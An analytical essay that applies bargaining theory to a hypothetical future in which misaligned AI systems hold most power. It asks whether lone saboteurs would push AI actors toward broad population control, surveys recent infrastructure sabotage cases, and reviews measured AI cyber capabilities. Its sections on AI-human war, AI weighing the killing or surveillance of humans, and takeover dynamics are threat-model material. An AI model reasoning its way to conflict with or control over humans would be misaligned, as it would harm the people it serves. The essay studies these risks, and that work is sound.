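# Lone human saboteurs and AI systems: the threat they pose and the responses it could provoke

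## The question and the argument in seven premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on data centres full of specialised chips, the power supply and cables that serve them, and the staff who keep them running, all of which people can attack. A lone saboteur is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction from an organisation or a state. A small cell is a handful of people who attack together without a larger organisation behind them. If attacks become easy enough, one such person or cell might destroy infrastructure that AI systems need, or kill a great many people. Whoever protects those systems would have to decide whether to look for the few dangerous people and stop them, or to restrict everyone.

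AI companies and governments already face a mild version of this choice. A harder version would arise in a hypothetical future where several AI systems with different goals from humans hold most of the world's power. These systems are roughly balanced, so none can simply defeat the others. Humans are far weaker but can still do damage, and they keep some land, money and political say because fighting them would be worse for the AI systems than leaving them alone. This arrangement is a settlement that both humans and AI systems prefer to open conflict, even if it leaves humans with little power. To understand how a saboteur could upset it, we first need to know why anyone would expect it to hold.

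### The bargaining model of war

The reasoning comes from the study of war between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when war harms both sides. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or money the war produced, because they would have avoided the losses from fighting.

In a simple model, two sides, A and B, dispute something they can divide, and x is A's share, from 0 to 1. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A cA and B cB, both above zero, so war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B on average. A prefers a deal to war if x is above p − cA, and B does if x is below p + cB, because B gets 1 − x. Since both costs are positive, p − cA is always less than p + cB, and both sides prefer any x in between to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining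 range. Its width is cA + cB, the total that war would waste.

In his own illustration, two people can either divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it, with an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI systems and humans are in conflict over stakes worth 100. The AI side would win a war with probability 0.95, and whoever won, the war would do 10 in damage to the AI side and 3 to humans. The AI side expects 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 from fighting, and humans expect 0.05 × 100 − 3 = 2. Even without goodwill, both sides would therefore do better with any split that gives the AI side between 85 and 98, which leaves humans with between 2 and 15. Humans can hold out for as much as 15 because they would win 5 on average by fighting, and the AI side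 would also suffer 10 in damage.

The costs of fighting in the model are relative to what each side could gain. Fearon notes that if two states see little to win from each other, the costs cA and cB are large even when neither expects much damage. So an AI system with plenty of energy and material elsewhere might find humans hardly worth fighting, but a shortage of both might make fighting worthwhile.

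The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side prefers an even chance at everything to a certain half. Third, the stakes can be divided, or the sides can make up the difference with payments, lotteries or concessions on something else.

Wars still happen, and Fearon attributes those between rational states mainly to two mechanisms. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. If human leaders in the example put their chance of winning at 50 percent instead of 5, they will hold out for 47, but the AI side will concede at most 15, so no deal is acceptable to both.

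The other mechanism is the inability to make a binding promise. Suppose both sides agree on the odds, but the AI side is growing stronger and in a few years will win with probability 0.99 and lose only 2 from fighting. It will then accept no less than 97, so humans who got 15 under the first deal can expect at most 3 under the next. With a 5 percent chance of victory today, they should still take the deal. If they had an even chance today, war would be worth 47 to them, while peace would give them at most 60 now and 3 later, so they would have a strong reason to fight early. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in this way.

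### Compromise or war between AI and humans

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, takes the model as grounds for optimism. He argues, against many writers on AI risk, that alien goals and superior power would not by themselves lead an AI system to attack, because the standard models of war never relied on shared goals. Economists routinely model strangers, firms and countries as indifferent to one another, yet do not predict constant war among them, because trade is usually cheaper and safer than violence. An AI system that wanted more resources could earn them lawfully, whereas a plot to take over the world might fail or be discovered too early. Barnett adds that most people expect genetically enhanced humans, or human minds copied onto computers, to trade with ordinary humans rather than dispossess them, and he sees no good reason to predict differently for AI.

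He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 percent, supposing that transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) arrives this century. He also doubts that a war would divide neatly into humans on one side and AI systems on the other.

His critics accept much of the model but dispute how well it fits conflict between humans and AI. Humans have no past wars against AI to judge their chances by, so wild overconfidence is more likely than it is between states. Humans would also have no way to know that a stronger AI side would keep its word. Keeping the peace also takes ongoing resources, and if guarding and verifying a settlement would use up more than fighting the war, there is no gain from settling.

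Another objection is that the human share might be too small to live on. Barnett has suggested that humans could live well on a tiny fraction of a much richer world, which may be true in the long run. In the early years, though, the contested resources are those on Earth. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would occupy about six million square kilometres, or 4 percent of the world's land, not counting farmland.

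The fullest academic treatment is gloomier than Barnett. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, wrote it partly in response to an online exchange between Barnett and the writer Wei Dai. In his version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the whole stake. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from fighting and any split between 0.4 and 0.6 beats war for both. (He prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is B's value for war. The most that A can get is one minus it.)

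Goldstein then argues that the conditions for a deal between humans and AI are unusually weak. Researchers have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and cannot easily read their plans from their inner workings. Many humans may refuse to believe that they could lose. AI capabilities may also jump suddenly, and some of the deals that humans would most want would themselves shift power. For example, an AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

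His third worry is that a war, once begun, might not stay limited. Human enemies have relied on focal points, boundaries that both sides recognise without discussion, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the sparing of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. His remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, and more trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop the idea of trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that rights to own property and make contracts would give AI systems more to lose from fighting. They concede that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

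Goldstein and the optimists disagree about how far the model extends. Goldstein applies it only to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He excludes dramatically stronger systems because the stronger side has less to lose from conflict as the gap in power grows, which he writes is also why nobody models the strategy of a human who steps on an ant-hill. Barnett holds that the model is robust to differences in power. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on why states do not disarm, partly supports Barnett by arguing that even a country almost certain to win would prefer some settlement to war.

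Both can be right, since a bargaining range can exist and still be worthless to the weaker side. If the AI side has a 0.999 chance of victory and a war cost of 0.1, it expects 99.8 out of 100 from fighting, so humans can get at most 0.2 from a bargain. A bargain is still possible in theory, but if guarding the peace against humans who break it costs the AI side more than 0.2, war becomes the better option for it. A tolerable settlement therefore belongs to the middle of the scale, where humans are weak but the war cost is high.

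If several AI systems balance one another, a system that devotes many resources to fighting humans may expose itself to its rivals. This makes war less attractive and widens the bargaining range. But the AI systems may also fail to keep the peace among themselves. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton adds a cause of war that more credible promises and greater openness would not remove. Each party may commit itself in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible, because it had to guess what the others would insist on.

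### Spoilers

All of this treats humanity as one party with one set of interests. Fearon acknowledges the simplification in a footnote, saying that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject. Goldstein also sets aside rivalries within each side, though he relaxes the assumption for AI systems, which in his account could wage a guerrilla war with little coordination. He mentions in passing that AI systems might one day fund police forces to protect themselves from rogue humans, but he does not ask how the existence of rogue humans would affect the bargain.

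Researchers who study civil war have faced a similar question. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, first published in 1997, describes spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. The damage can exceed that of the war the peace was meant to end. When Jonas Savimbi, the leader of the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, rejected the result of the 1992 election and went back to fighting, about 300,000 people died. In Mozambique, RENAMO stalled and threatened to return to war, but eventually accepted an election defeat and disarmed. Stedman attributes the difference largely to whether the outside powers and organisations overseeing each peace had a coherent strategy for protecting it.

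He sorts spoilers by what they want. Limited spoilers have a bounded demand, such as redress of a grievance, which a settlement can sometimes meet. Greedy spoilers demand more when they can do so with little effort or risk. Total spoilers want exclusive power and will not compromise, so those who guard the peace have to defeat them or deprive them of influence. He also separates those who sign an agreement and cheat, who tend to work by stealth, from those who attack it from outside, who tend to use open violence.

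Stedman's concept of a spoiler has to be adapted to cover a lone saboteur. Stedman writes about organised factions with leaders, troops and a possible place in negotiations. An individual has none of these, and nobody can offer one person in eight billion a share of power. Stedman also applies the term only once there is a peace to undermine. No settlement between humans and AI systems exists today, so a person who burns down a data centre this year is a saboteur but not yet a spoiler. Adapted to this case, a spoiler is anyone, including a person acting alone, who uses violence to wreck a settlement that others have accepted.

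There are good reasons to expect such people. No institution can sign a deal for every human being, and a government that signed for its citizens would not change what each of them wants. Some may value revenge, or the end of AI, above any share of the stakes. Fearon assumes that no party enjoys fighting for its own sake, which is reasonable for states but less reasonable for every member of a large population. An imposed or badly designed peace can also encourage spoiling, according to GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, a summary of research on civil wars. A deal that leaves humans with between 2% and 15% of the stakes would strike many of them as imposed.

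An attack by one person could also revive the private-information problem between the two sides. The AI systems would have to establish who carried it out (attribution), and a human government that had secretly ordered the attack would have strong reason to blame a lone fanatic. If the AI systems guessed wrong, they might punish a side that had kept its word, or even conclude that no human promise could be trusted. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an AGI could come to see humans as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them. Whether AI systems in that position would prefer killing humans to monitoring them is a separate dispute.

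### The argument

From these pieces one can build an argument that AI actors, meaning those who decide how to protect AI infrastructure, would end up controlling everyone:

1. The means of large-scale harm are getting cheaper.
2. Some people will use them against AI systems.
3. Such attacks can reach what AI systems need in order to run.
4. Redundancy (spare capacity or copies that take over when a part fails) and hardening (making a single site or system harder to damage or enter) do not make the losses tolerable.
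5. Agreements and threats do not restrain these people.
6. Targeted responses, meaning coercive action only against people whom evidence singles out, miss too many of them.
7. Broad population control, meaning restrictions on everyone or on a whole group whatever the evidence about each person, would work and would cost less than the harm it prevents.

Therefore AI actors would choose broad population control.

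None of the seven premises is absurd, but the argument needs all of them. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, all seven would be true about 21 percent of the time. They are not independent, since cheaper weapons, for instance, make it more likely that somebody will use one and also increase the harm done by each attacker the police miss. The figure is therefore only a warning against feeling sure of the conclusion because each premise is plausible.

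Even if one grants every premise, the argument also has logical gaps. Redundancy, deterrence and targeted policing might each be inadequate alone but sufficient together. Suppose that threats and agreements dissuade half of the would-be attackers, police stop four-fifths of the rest, and good engineering defeats half of the attacks that go ahead. One would-be attacker in twenty then does serious harm. That rate would be tolerable for broken cooling systems but not for engineered pandemics. A policy can also be better than doing nothing and still be worse than some alternative. An AI system might do better to move its hardware out of human reach, or to offer humans a more generous settlement that fewer of them would want to wreck.

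Even if one of the premises is false, broad control could still happen. Governments have put whole populations under surveillance for reasons unrelated to AI, and an AI actor might have its own reasons for seeking broad control.

### Two meanings of "AI actor"

The word "actor" in the conclusion can mean the company or state that decides how to protect AI infrastructure today, or an AI system, acting for itself, that makes this decision in the imagined future. These actors are very different, and the choice looks different to each of them.

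A company can hire guards, spread its machines over several sites and call the police, but it cannot put a country under surveillance without a government's help. A government can, but its officials must live in the society they restrict and, in a democracy, answer to its voters. An AI system acting for itself might face neither constraint. It would instead be limited by rival AI systems, any remaining need for human labour, and whatever goals it turned out to have. The claim that broad control "costs less than the harm it prevents" therefore means something different for each actor, because the burden falls on different parties.

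Evidence about companies and states is available now. Researchers can measure what attacks have cost and how much AI tools reduce the skill needed to carry them out. Court records and news archives show who has attacked AI companies and their buildings, and past outages show how quickly computing services recover. Political scientists have studied how much threats and peace deals restrain violent individuals, and police records give some idea of how many lone attackers the authorities find in time. Evidence of this kind can test every premise up to and including the one about targeted responses, at least as a claim about the present.

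Some of those findings should carry over to a world that AI systems run, since the attackers would still be human. Others may not, because the hardware behind future AI systems could be much more dispersed or much more concentrated than today's, and those systems might search for attackers with better tools than any police force now has.

The premise about broad control is the hardest to test. There is a historical record of mass surveillance by states and the harm it did, though little of that record concerns attacks on computing infrastructure. There is no record of AI systems acting for themselves, so one has to reason from assumed goals. It is therefore a mistake to infer how a ruling AI system would treat humans from a company's decision to fortify its data centres, or to infer how a cloud provider would behave from a hypothetical machine's indifference to privacy.

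## Who counts as a lone saboteur, and what such people have done

Past attacks give some idea of how much damage one person or a few people can do. But states are behind many acts of sabotage, and we can learn little from those about what someone can do with only their own money, time and knowledge. So we have to decide whose attacks count before comparing the damage.

A saboteur is "lone" if they act without outside direction. They may still have read a group's manifesto, got equipment from somebody else or told a friend about the plan. Someone who attacks a target that an organisation chose, or attacks for an organisation's pay, is not a lone saboteur, even if they carry out the attack alone. The members of a small cell direct one another but take orders from nobody outside it. Neither definition requires a political motive or success.

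Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, is a clear case of a lone saboteur even though he never damaged anything. In January 2021 he told an FBI informant that he planned to blow up an Amazon data centre, and he later said he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, in *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. An undercover FBI employee gave him inert devices that April, and agents arrested him after he loaded them into his car. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison. The case is good evidence of his intent, but it gives little indication of what he could have done alone, since the FBI supplied his only bombs.

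On 21 June 2026, a 23-year-old man allegedly broke into an electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona, and caused an explosion and fire with a homemade device. The substation supplies a nearby data centre. The damage was $148,000, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*, and the suspect went to hospital in critical condition with severe burns. He had called the emergency services himself, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges*. The charges include arson and burglary, and the court has set bail at $1 million and scheduled the trial for 10 March 2027. Neither outlet reports that the data centre lost power. Neither gives a motive, so it is unclear whether he was targeting the data centre.

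### Insiders

An insider attacks using access that an employer or client has granted, such as a key, a password or a place on the night shift. Insiders often act alone, so they overlap with lone saboteurs. The distinction matters because a fence doesn't stop someone with a key, and because an insider's attack is weak evidence of what people without that access could do.

Anthony Warner, who bombed Nashville, Tennessee, on Christmas Day 2020, comes fairly close to the line between outsider and insider. He parked a recreational vehicle on Second Avenue, broadcast a warning for people to leave, and blew up the vehicle with himself inside. He had done electronic work for businesses there when he was younger, and the FBI's lead agent on the case said in WSMV4's *FBI: Nashville Christmas Day bomber wanted explosion to break 'reincarnation loop'* that personal and professional ties had drawn him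 to the street. But he was not an insider, because he attacked from a public road and needed nobody's permission to be there.

The explosion heavily damaged more than 40 buildings, including an AT&T network facility. Phone and data services failed for days over hundreds of miles, according to *Panel Finds Police Could Have Done More to Prevent Nashville Bombing*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The local TV station WTVF reported outages in at least seven states and severe disruption to 911 lines. ASIS International counts eight people injured, but *FBI: Nashville bomber driven by conspiracies, paranoia* (Tucker and Balsamo, 2021) gives three. Nobody could be prosecuted because Warner was dead and had no accomplices.

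The FBI concluded that Warner had acted alone, that he wanted to end his own life and that the bombing was not terrorism. Tucker and Balsamo report that its investigators found no indication that he chose the location because of AT&T. If so, the most widespread outage that any of these attackers caused was a side effect. It is worrying that one man could disrupt a whole region's telephones, apparently without trying to, but an accident like this does not show that someone who wanted such an outage could cause one at will.

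### State proxies

A state proxy carries out an attack that a government has ordered or paid for. Proxies can be hard to tell from independent attackers, because governments often recruit them through intermediaries and some proxies do not know who they are really working for.

The fire at a satellite ground station in Poland on 23 September 2026 was probably a proxy attack. Exatel, a state-owned telecommunications company, operates the station, which is about 40 kilometres south of Warsaw. The station carries internet traffic to Ukraine and serves Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The fire damaged electrical equipment, according to BNT's *Четирима арестувани в Германия след палеж на наземна станция на "Старлинк"*, but the station kept working, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany detains two Turkish citizens over Polish Starlink blaze*.

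German police detained two Turkish citizens suspected of setting the fire, a woman suspected of driving them, and a fourth person whose role investigators are still examining. The Polish minister responsible for the intelligence services said there was "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was behind the fire, according to UNN's *Poland accused Russia of setting fire to a Starlink station*. DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack* reports that Turkish police then arrested 85 people.

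An operation with 85 participants would be too large to count as a lone attack or the work of a small cell. But an arrest does not establish guilt, and a wide police sweep may also bring in suspects' contacts who had no part in the crime. Poland's accusation against Russia has not yet come before a court either. In a similar case, a British court convicted three men over an arson attack in March 2024 on a London warehouse that held Starlink equipment for Ukraine. Prosecutors said Russian intelligence had planned it. UNN also reports that the Associated Press has tracked more than 210 incidents across Europe since February 2022 that Western officials link to Russia. Counting all of these as the work of independent local arsonists would greatly exaggerate what such people do.

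An attack by one person can also be mistaken for the work of a foreign power. On 1 September 2026, somebody attacked substations near power plants in eastern Germany and near Cologne. The German government had recently blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport, and senior security officials in both affected states said they could not rule out a foreign power in the substation attacks. Three days after those attacks, the interior minister said he believed a single climate activist was responsible. On 8 September, police arrested a 48-year-old man who had explosives with him near another power plant, according to ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026).

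At least two of the attempts worked. RMF24's *Wpadł na stacji benzynowej. Podejrzany o akty sabotażu w Niemczech zatrzymany* reports that one shut down several generating units near Cologne, but neither outlet gives a number of households without power. Many other devices failed or never went off. By 7 September the authorities had found 21 in the state of Saxony alone, according to the public prosecutors there (Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Dresden, 2026). Their appeal for information published two days earlier, *Angriffe auf elektrische Infrastruktur in Sachsen* (2026), refers to attempted disruption, which suggests that the devices found there by then had not cut off the power supply.

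It is unclear whether the suspect in the German coal plant sabotage acted alone. Letters that reached German media carried his full name and claimed that he had acted alone and that left-wing groups "had nothing to do with it", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *German police arrest suspect in coal plant sabotage spree*. A person protecting accomplices would write the same thing, and investigators were still checking the claim after his arrest. The federal prosecutor took over the case on 10 September as constitutional sabotage, an offence under section 88 of the German criminal code, and does not allege that he was directed from abroad, according to Großwald's *Federal Prosecutor Takes Over the Grid-Sabotage Case as Constitutional Sabotage* (2026).

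German prosecutors have a separate charge for people they believe to be working for a foreign power. In January 2026 they charged a Ukrainian man with conspiracy to commit arson and, under section 87, with intelligence activities for sabotage purposes, according to the Generalbundesanwalt's *Indictment Filed for Conspiracy to Commit Arson and Espionage for Sabotage Purposes*. The choice of charge shows only what prosecutors think happened.

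### Small cells and organised factions

An organised faction, like those in the civil wars Stedman studied, can lose members and carry on fighting, but a small cell has no reserve of members to replace its losses. In practice, outsiders may know nothing about an attacker except a signature on a website.

On 3 January 2026 arsonists destroyed power cables in south-west Berlin, cutting electricity to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in freezing weather. The grid operator reconnected roughly 10,000 households within a day, but most had no power until 7 January. It was reportedly the city's longest blackout since the Second World War. Hospitals and some other important buildings ran on emergency generators. A group calling itself Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility and cited the energy demands of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack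 on key energy infrastructure*. Federal prosecutors opened an investigation into suspected sabotage, arson and membership of a terrorist organisation, among other offences, according to The Straits Times' *German prosecutors launch 'terror' probe into Berlin blackout*.

Germany's domestic intelligence service dates the Volcano Group's arson attacks back to 2011. The authorities think the group is decentralised, and by mid-January they had not publicly identified any members. Since the blackout, people claiming to belong to the original 2011 group have issued their own statement. The same few people may have carried out every attack in the group's name, or different cells may have adopted the name over the years. People with no connection to the group could also use the name.

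*Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026), citing the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, reported that the federal police had identified suspects by July. The report did not give a number. Until investigators or a court establish how many people were involved, nobody can say with confidence whether one person, a small cell or something larger caused the January blackout.

An earlier Berlin attack looks more like the work of a cell. In September 2025 a fire cut power to about 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses around the Adlershof technology park, which houses companies in fields such as information technology and robotics. Damage estimates run as high as €70 million. Investigators suspect four people aged 28 to 36 from the far-left scene, and in March 2026 the police searched 17 flats and other premises. According to The Munich Eye's *Berlin Power Outage Suspects Challenge Seizure of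 Mobile Devices*, the suspects are contesting the seizure of their phones and other devices, and the contents could be inadmissible as evidence if they win.

If the accusation is true, four people caused losses averaging around €1,300 for each household and business that lost power. The average is probably misleading, because a laboratory or a factory would lose far more than a flat.

### Protesters

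A saboteur, as the term is used here, is someone who attacks property or people. Saboteurs may hold the same opinions about AI as lawful protesters, but they differ in what they do. Marching, publishing furious articles and belonging to a radical group do not count as sabotage, and neither does some illegal civil disobedience, such as blocking a road.

This line matters because a person can cross it. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to the authorities, he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, smashed glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the place down. Two years earlier he had been active in an online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. FOX 11 Los Angeles'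 *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that PauseAI condemned the violence, as did the Future of Life Institute, another group critical of AI.

Altman's gate caught fire briefly before security staff put it out, and nobody was hurt, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Police arrested the man at the headquarters. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. His lawyer said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures and was in a mental health crisis at the time, and the judge ordered an evaluation. The state charges alone carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

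The next day, 11 April, a 48-year-old Irishman allegedly spent several hours using an axe, other tools and chemicals to wreck a US military transport plane parked at Shannon Airport in Ireland. This attack caused far greater losses, with damage of about $60 million, according to Hindustan Times' *'Not spontaneous vandalism'*.

Supporters call the man an anti-war activist, and campaigners have long protested at Shannon against the US military's use of the airport. If the allegations are true, the attack was sabotage under the definition used here, though some campaigners might also call it a protest. Nothing in the published account suggests that he wanted to hurt anybody. Irish police arrested him at the scene and charged him with criminal damage. American prosecutors have since charged him with destroying government property, which carries up to 10 years in prison, but he is not in US custody.

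The $60 million figure is uncertain. The Hindustan Times gives it as both the value of the aircraft and the cost of the damage, which would make the plane a total loss, but the prosecutors it quotes say only "tens of millions of dollars". Even the lower end of that range would be a very large loss for one person to cause with such simple means. However, the attack depended on an unusually expensive object standing where one man could reach it, and he might not have been able to do equal damage to a data centre.

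### Typical and worst damage

| Attack | People | Reported damage | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville, December 2020 | 1 | More than 40 buildings; three or eight people injured | Phone and data services in at least seven states, for days |
| Amazon data centre plot, 2021 | 1 | None | None |
| Adlershof, September 2025 | 4 suspects | Up to €70 million | Power to about 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses, for a time |
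| South-west Berlin, January 2026 | Unknown | Power cables destroyed | Power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, mostly for about four days |
| Altman's home and OpenAI, April 2026 | 1 suspect | A gate and glass doors | None |
| Shannon Airport, April 2026 | 1 suspect | About $60 million | One military aircraft |
| Mesa substation, June 2026 | 1 suspect | $148,000 | None reported |
| German grid, September 2026 | 1 suspect | At least two short circuits | Several generating units |
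| Polish ground station, September 2026 | 4 held in Germany; 85 arrests in Turkey | Electrical equipment | None: the station kept working |

Six of these cases involve one known attacker or suspect. The total harm to other people's property was small for a large company in three of them: the Amazon plot, the attack on Altman's home and the Mesa explosion. The attacks on the German grid did more damage, although most of the devices seem to have failed. Nashville and Shannon were far worse. The alleged loss at Shannon was about 400 times the loss at Mesa, so an average across the six would depend mostly on whether Shannon was included.

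The attackers' aims are a poor guide to the damage they caused. Pendley hoped to take down most of the internet but damaged nothing. Warner cut off telephones in several states, seemingly by accident. The Volcano Group said afterwards that it would have chosen a warmer time of year if it had known the full consequences. An AI actor would therefore learn little about the likely damage by counting people with extreme aims.

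The reports on these attacks mention no deaths other than Warner's own and no AI company losing computing capacity. Individuals and small groups have caused serious local disruption, but no recorded attack has yet seriously set back AI or come close to mass killing. The main worry for mass killing is biological weapons, which have a separate history.

Most of these accounts come from news reports and official statements, which cover attacks unevenly. People who abandon their plans, or whose fires are mistaken for accidents, rarely appear in them. A brief gate fire at Altman's house made national news, but it would hardly have done so at an unknown person's house. The damage figures tend to be early estimates, and some come from the prosecution. Of the people accused in the nine cases, only Pendley has a reported conviction, so several details could change at trial.

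In 2019, before the Nashville bombing, a woman who knew Warner told the police that he was building a bomb in his vehicle. Officers went to his home, but nobody answered the door, and the inquiry eventually stalled. If they had got inside the vehicle and found explosives, his might have been an obscure weapons case that no study of infrastructure attacks would include.

Because so many failures go unseen, the typical attempt probably achieves even less than these cases suggest. Very destructive attacks, such as one that leaves 45,000 households without heating in January, are harder to miss. A regional outage lasting several days is therefore a reasonable minimum for the worst that one person can cause, as are losses in the tens of millions of dollars if the Shannon allegations hold up. The worst could be greater, because police stopped some attackers before they could act or strike again,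 and a few years of cases are too few to reveal a rare catastrophe. The share of attempts that succeed is also unknown, because nobody knows how many people have tried.

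## Whether the means of large-scale harm are getting cheaper

An attack can become "cheaper" in at least four ways. The equipment can cost less, the attacker can need less skill, an attempt can be more likely to succeed, or each success can do more harm for the same effort. These can change independently, though people often conflate them. Axes have been affordable for centuries, and the alleged losses at Shannon were large because of what was within reach of one. A free virology textbook makes knowledge cheaper, but most of its readers would still fail in a laboratory.

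*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) similarly estimates the expected yearly damage from cyberattacks by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The price of an attack and the skill it requires mainly affect the first two, because they determine who can try and how often.

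Suppose that 100 people each make one attempt a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A tool that doubles both the number of attackers and their success rate raises it to $40 million. But if the tool's only effect is to attract 900 novices who almost always fail, attempts rise tenfold and the expected loss barely changes. So we can infer little about harm from a fall in the price or skill required unless we also know how the success rate changes.

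Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind, each for a different type of cyberattack. They asked cybersecurity experts, and language models acting as experts, how much AI would change each factor. In seven of the nine, 2025 AI systems raised the expected damage, and no single factor drove the increase in all seven. The team sensibly advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which are informed guesses about how test scores translate into crime.

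### Easy nukes

The best-known argument that cheap destruction could be ruinous is a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough.

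Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would eventually have made it too. Governments could have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. In Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity, under constant surveillance and police raids. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. Either version could happen even if only a tiny fraction of the millions of people able to destroy a city wanted to do so.

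What Bostrom calls a type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to destroy civilisation, even if they suffer greatly for it, make its devastation extremely likely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (today, more than 1.2 billion people) or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The definition assumes that police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, that global cooperation stays weak, and that human motives stay as varied as they are now. Bostrom's remedy relies heavily on surveillance, which is relevant to the premise about broad population control.

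Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other in this definition. Bostrom considers five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky, fairly small nuclear bomb. He thinks this might not count as a type-1 vulnerability, because most cities would probably survive. It would count if the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent that would kill billions after one release, because only one group would have to succeed. If ten such groups tried every year, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 40 percent in the first year and 92 percent within five years.

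Bostrom says it is an open question whether any such technology is waiting to be discovered, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none is. The thought experiment shows that a safe past is weak evidence of a safe future, since nobody in 1933 knew how hard nuclear bombs would be to make. The premise requires less than Bostrom's definition does, because an AI actor might respond to losses far smaller than a billion deaths. But it does require that large-scale harm is becoming easier, and establishing that trend takes measurements of real technologies, which the thought experiment doesn't provide.

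### Cyberattacks

The clearest measured trend is in computer hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on security problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

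In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, but the size of the gap is hard to measure because they solved nearly all of the longest tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and for many of the others AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long they take. However, AISI also caps how much text a model can read and write on each task, which understates what the newest models can do. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for there to be no growth.

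AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the simulated networks had no defences, and AISI gave the models their initial access.

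OpenAI's rating of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, provides more evidence about protected systems. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the company's rules, a model can qualify in either of two ways. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is close to the first condition. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement. Declaring a product dangerous has a downside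 for the company, which slowed Astra's release because of the risk, but it also advertises how capable the product is.

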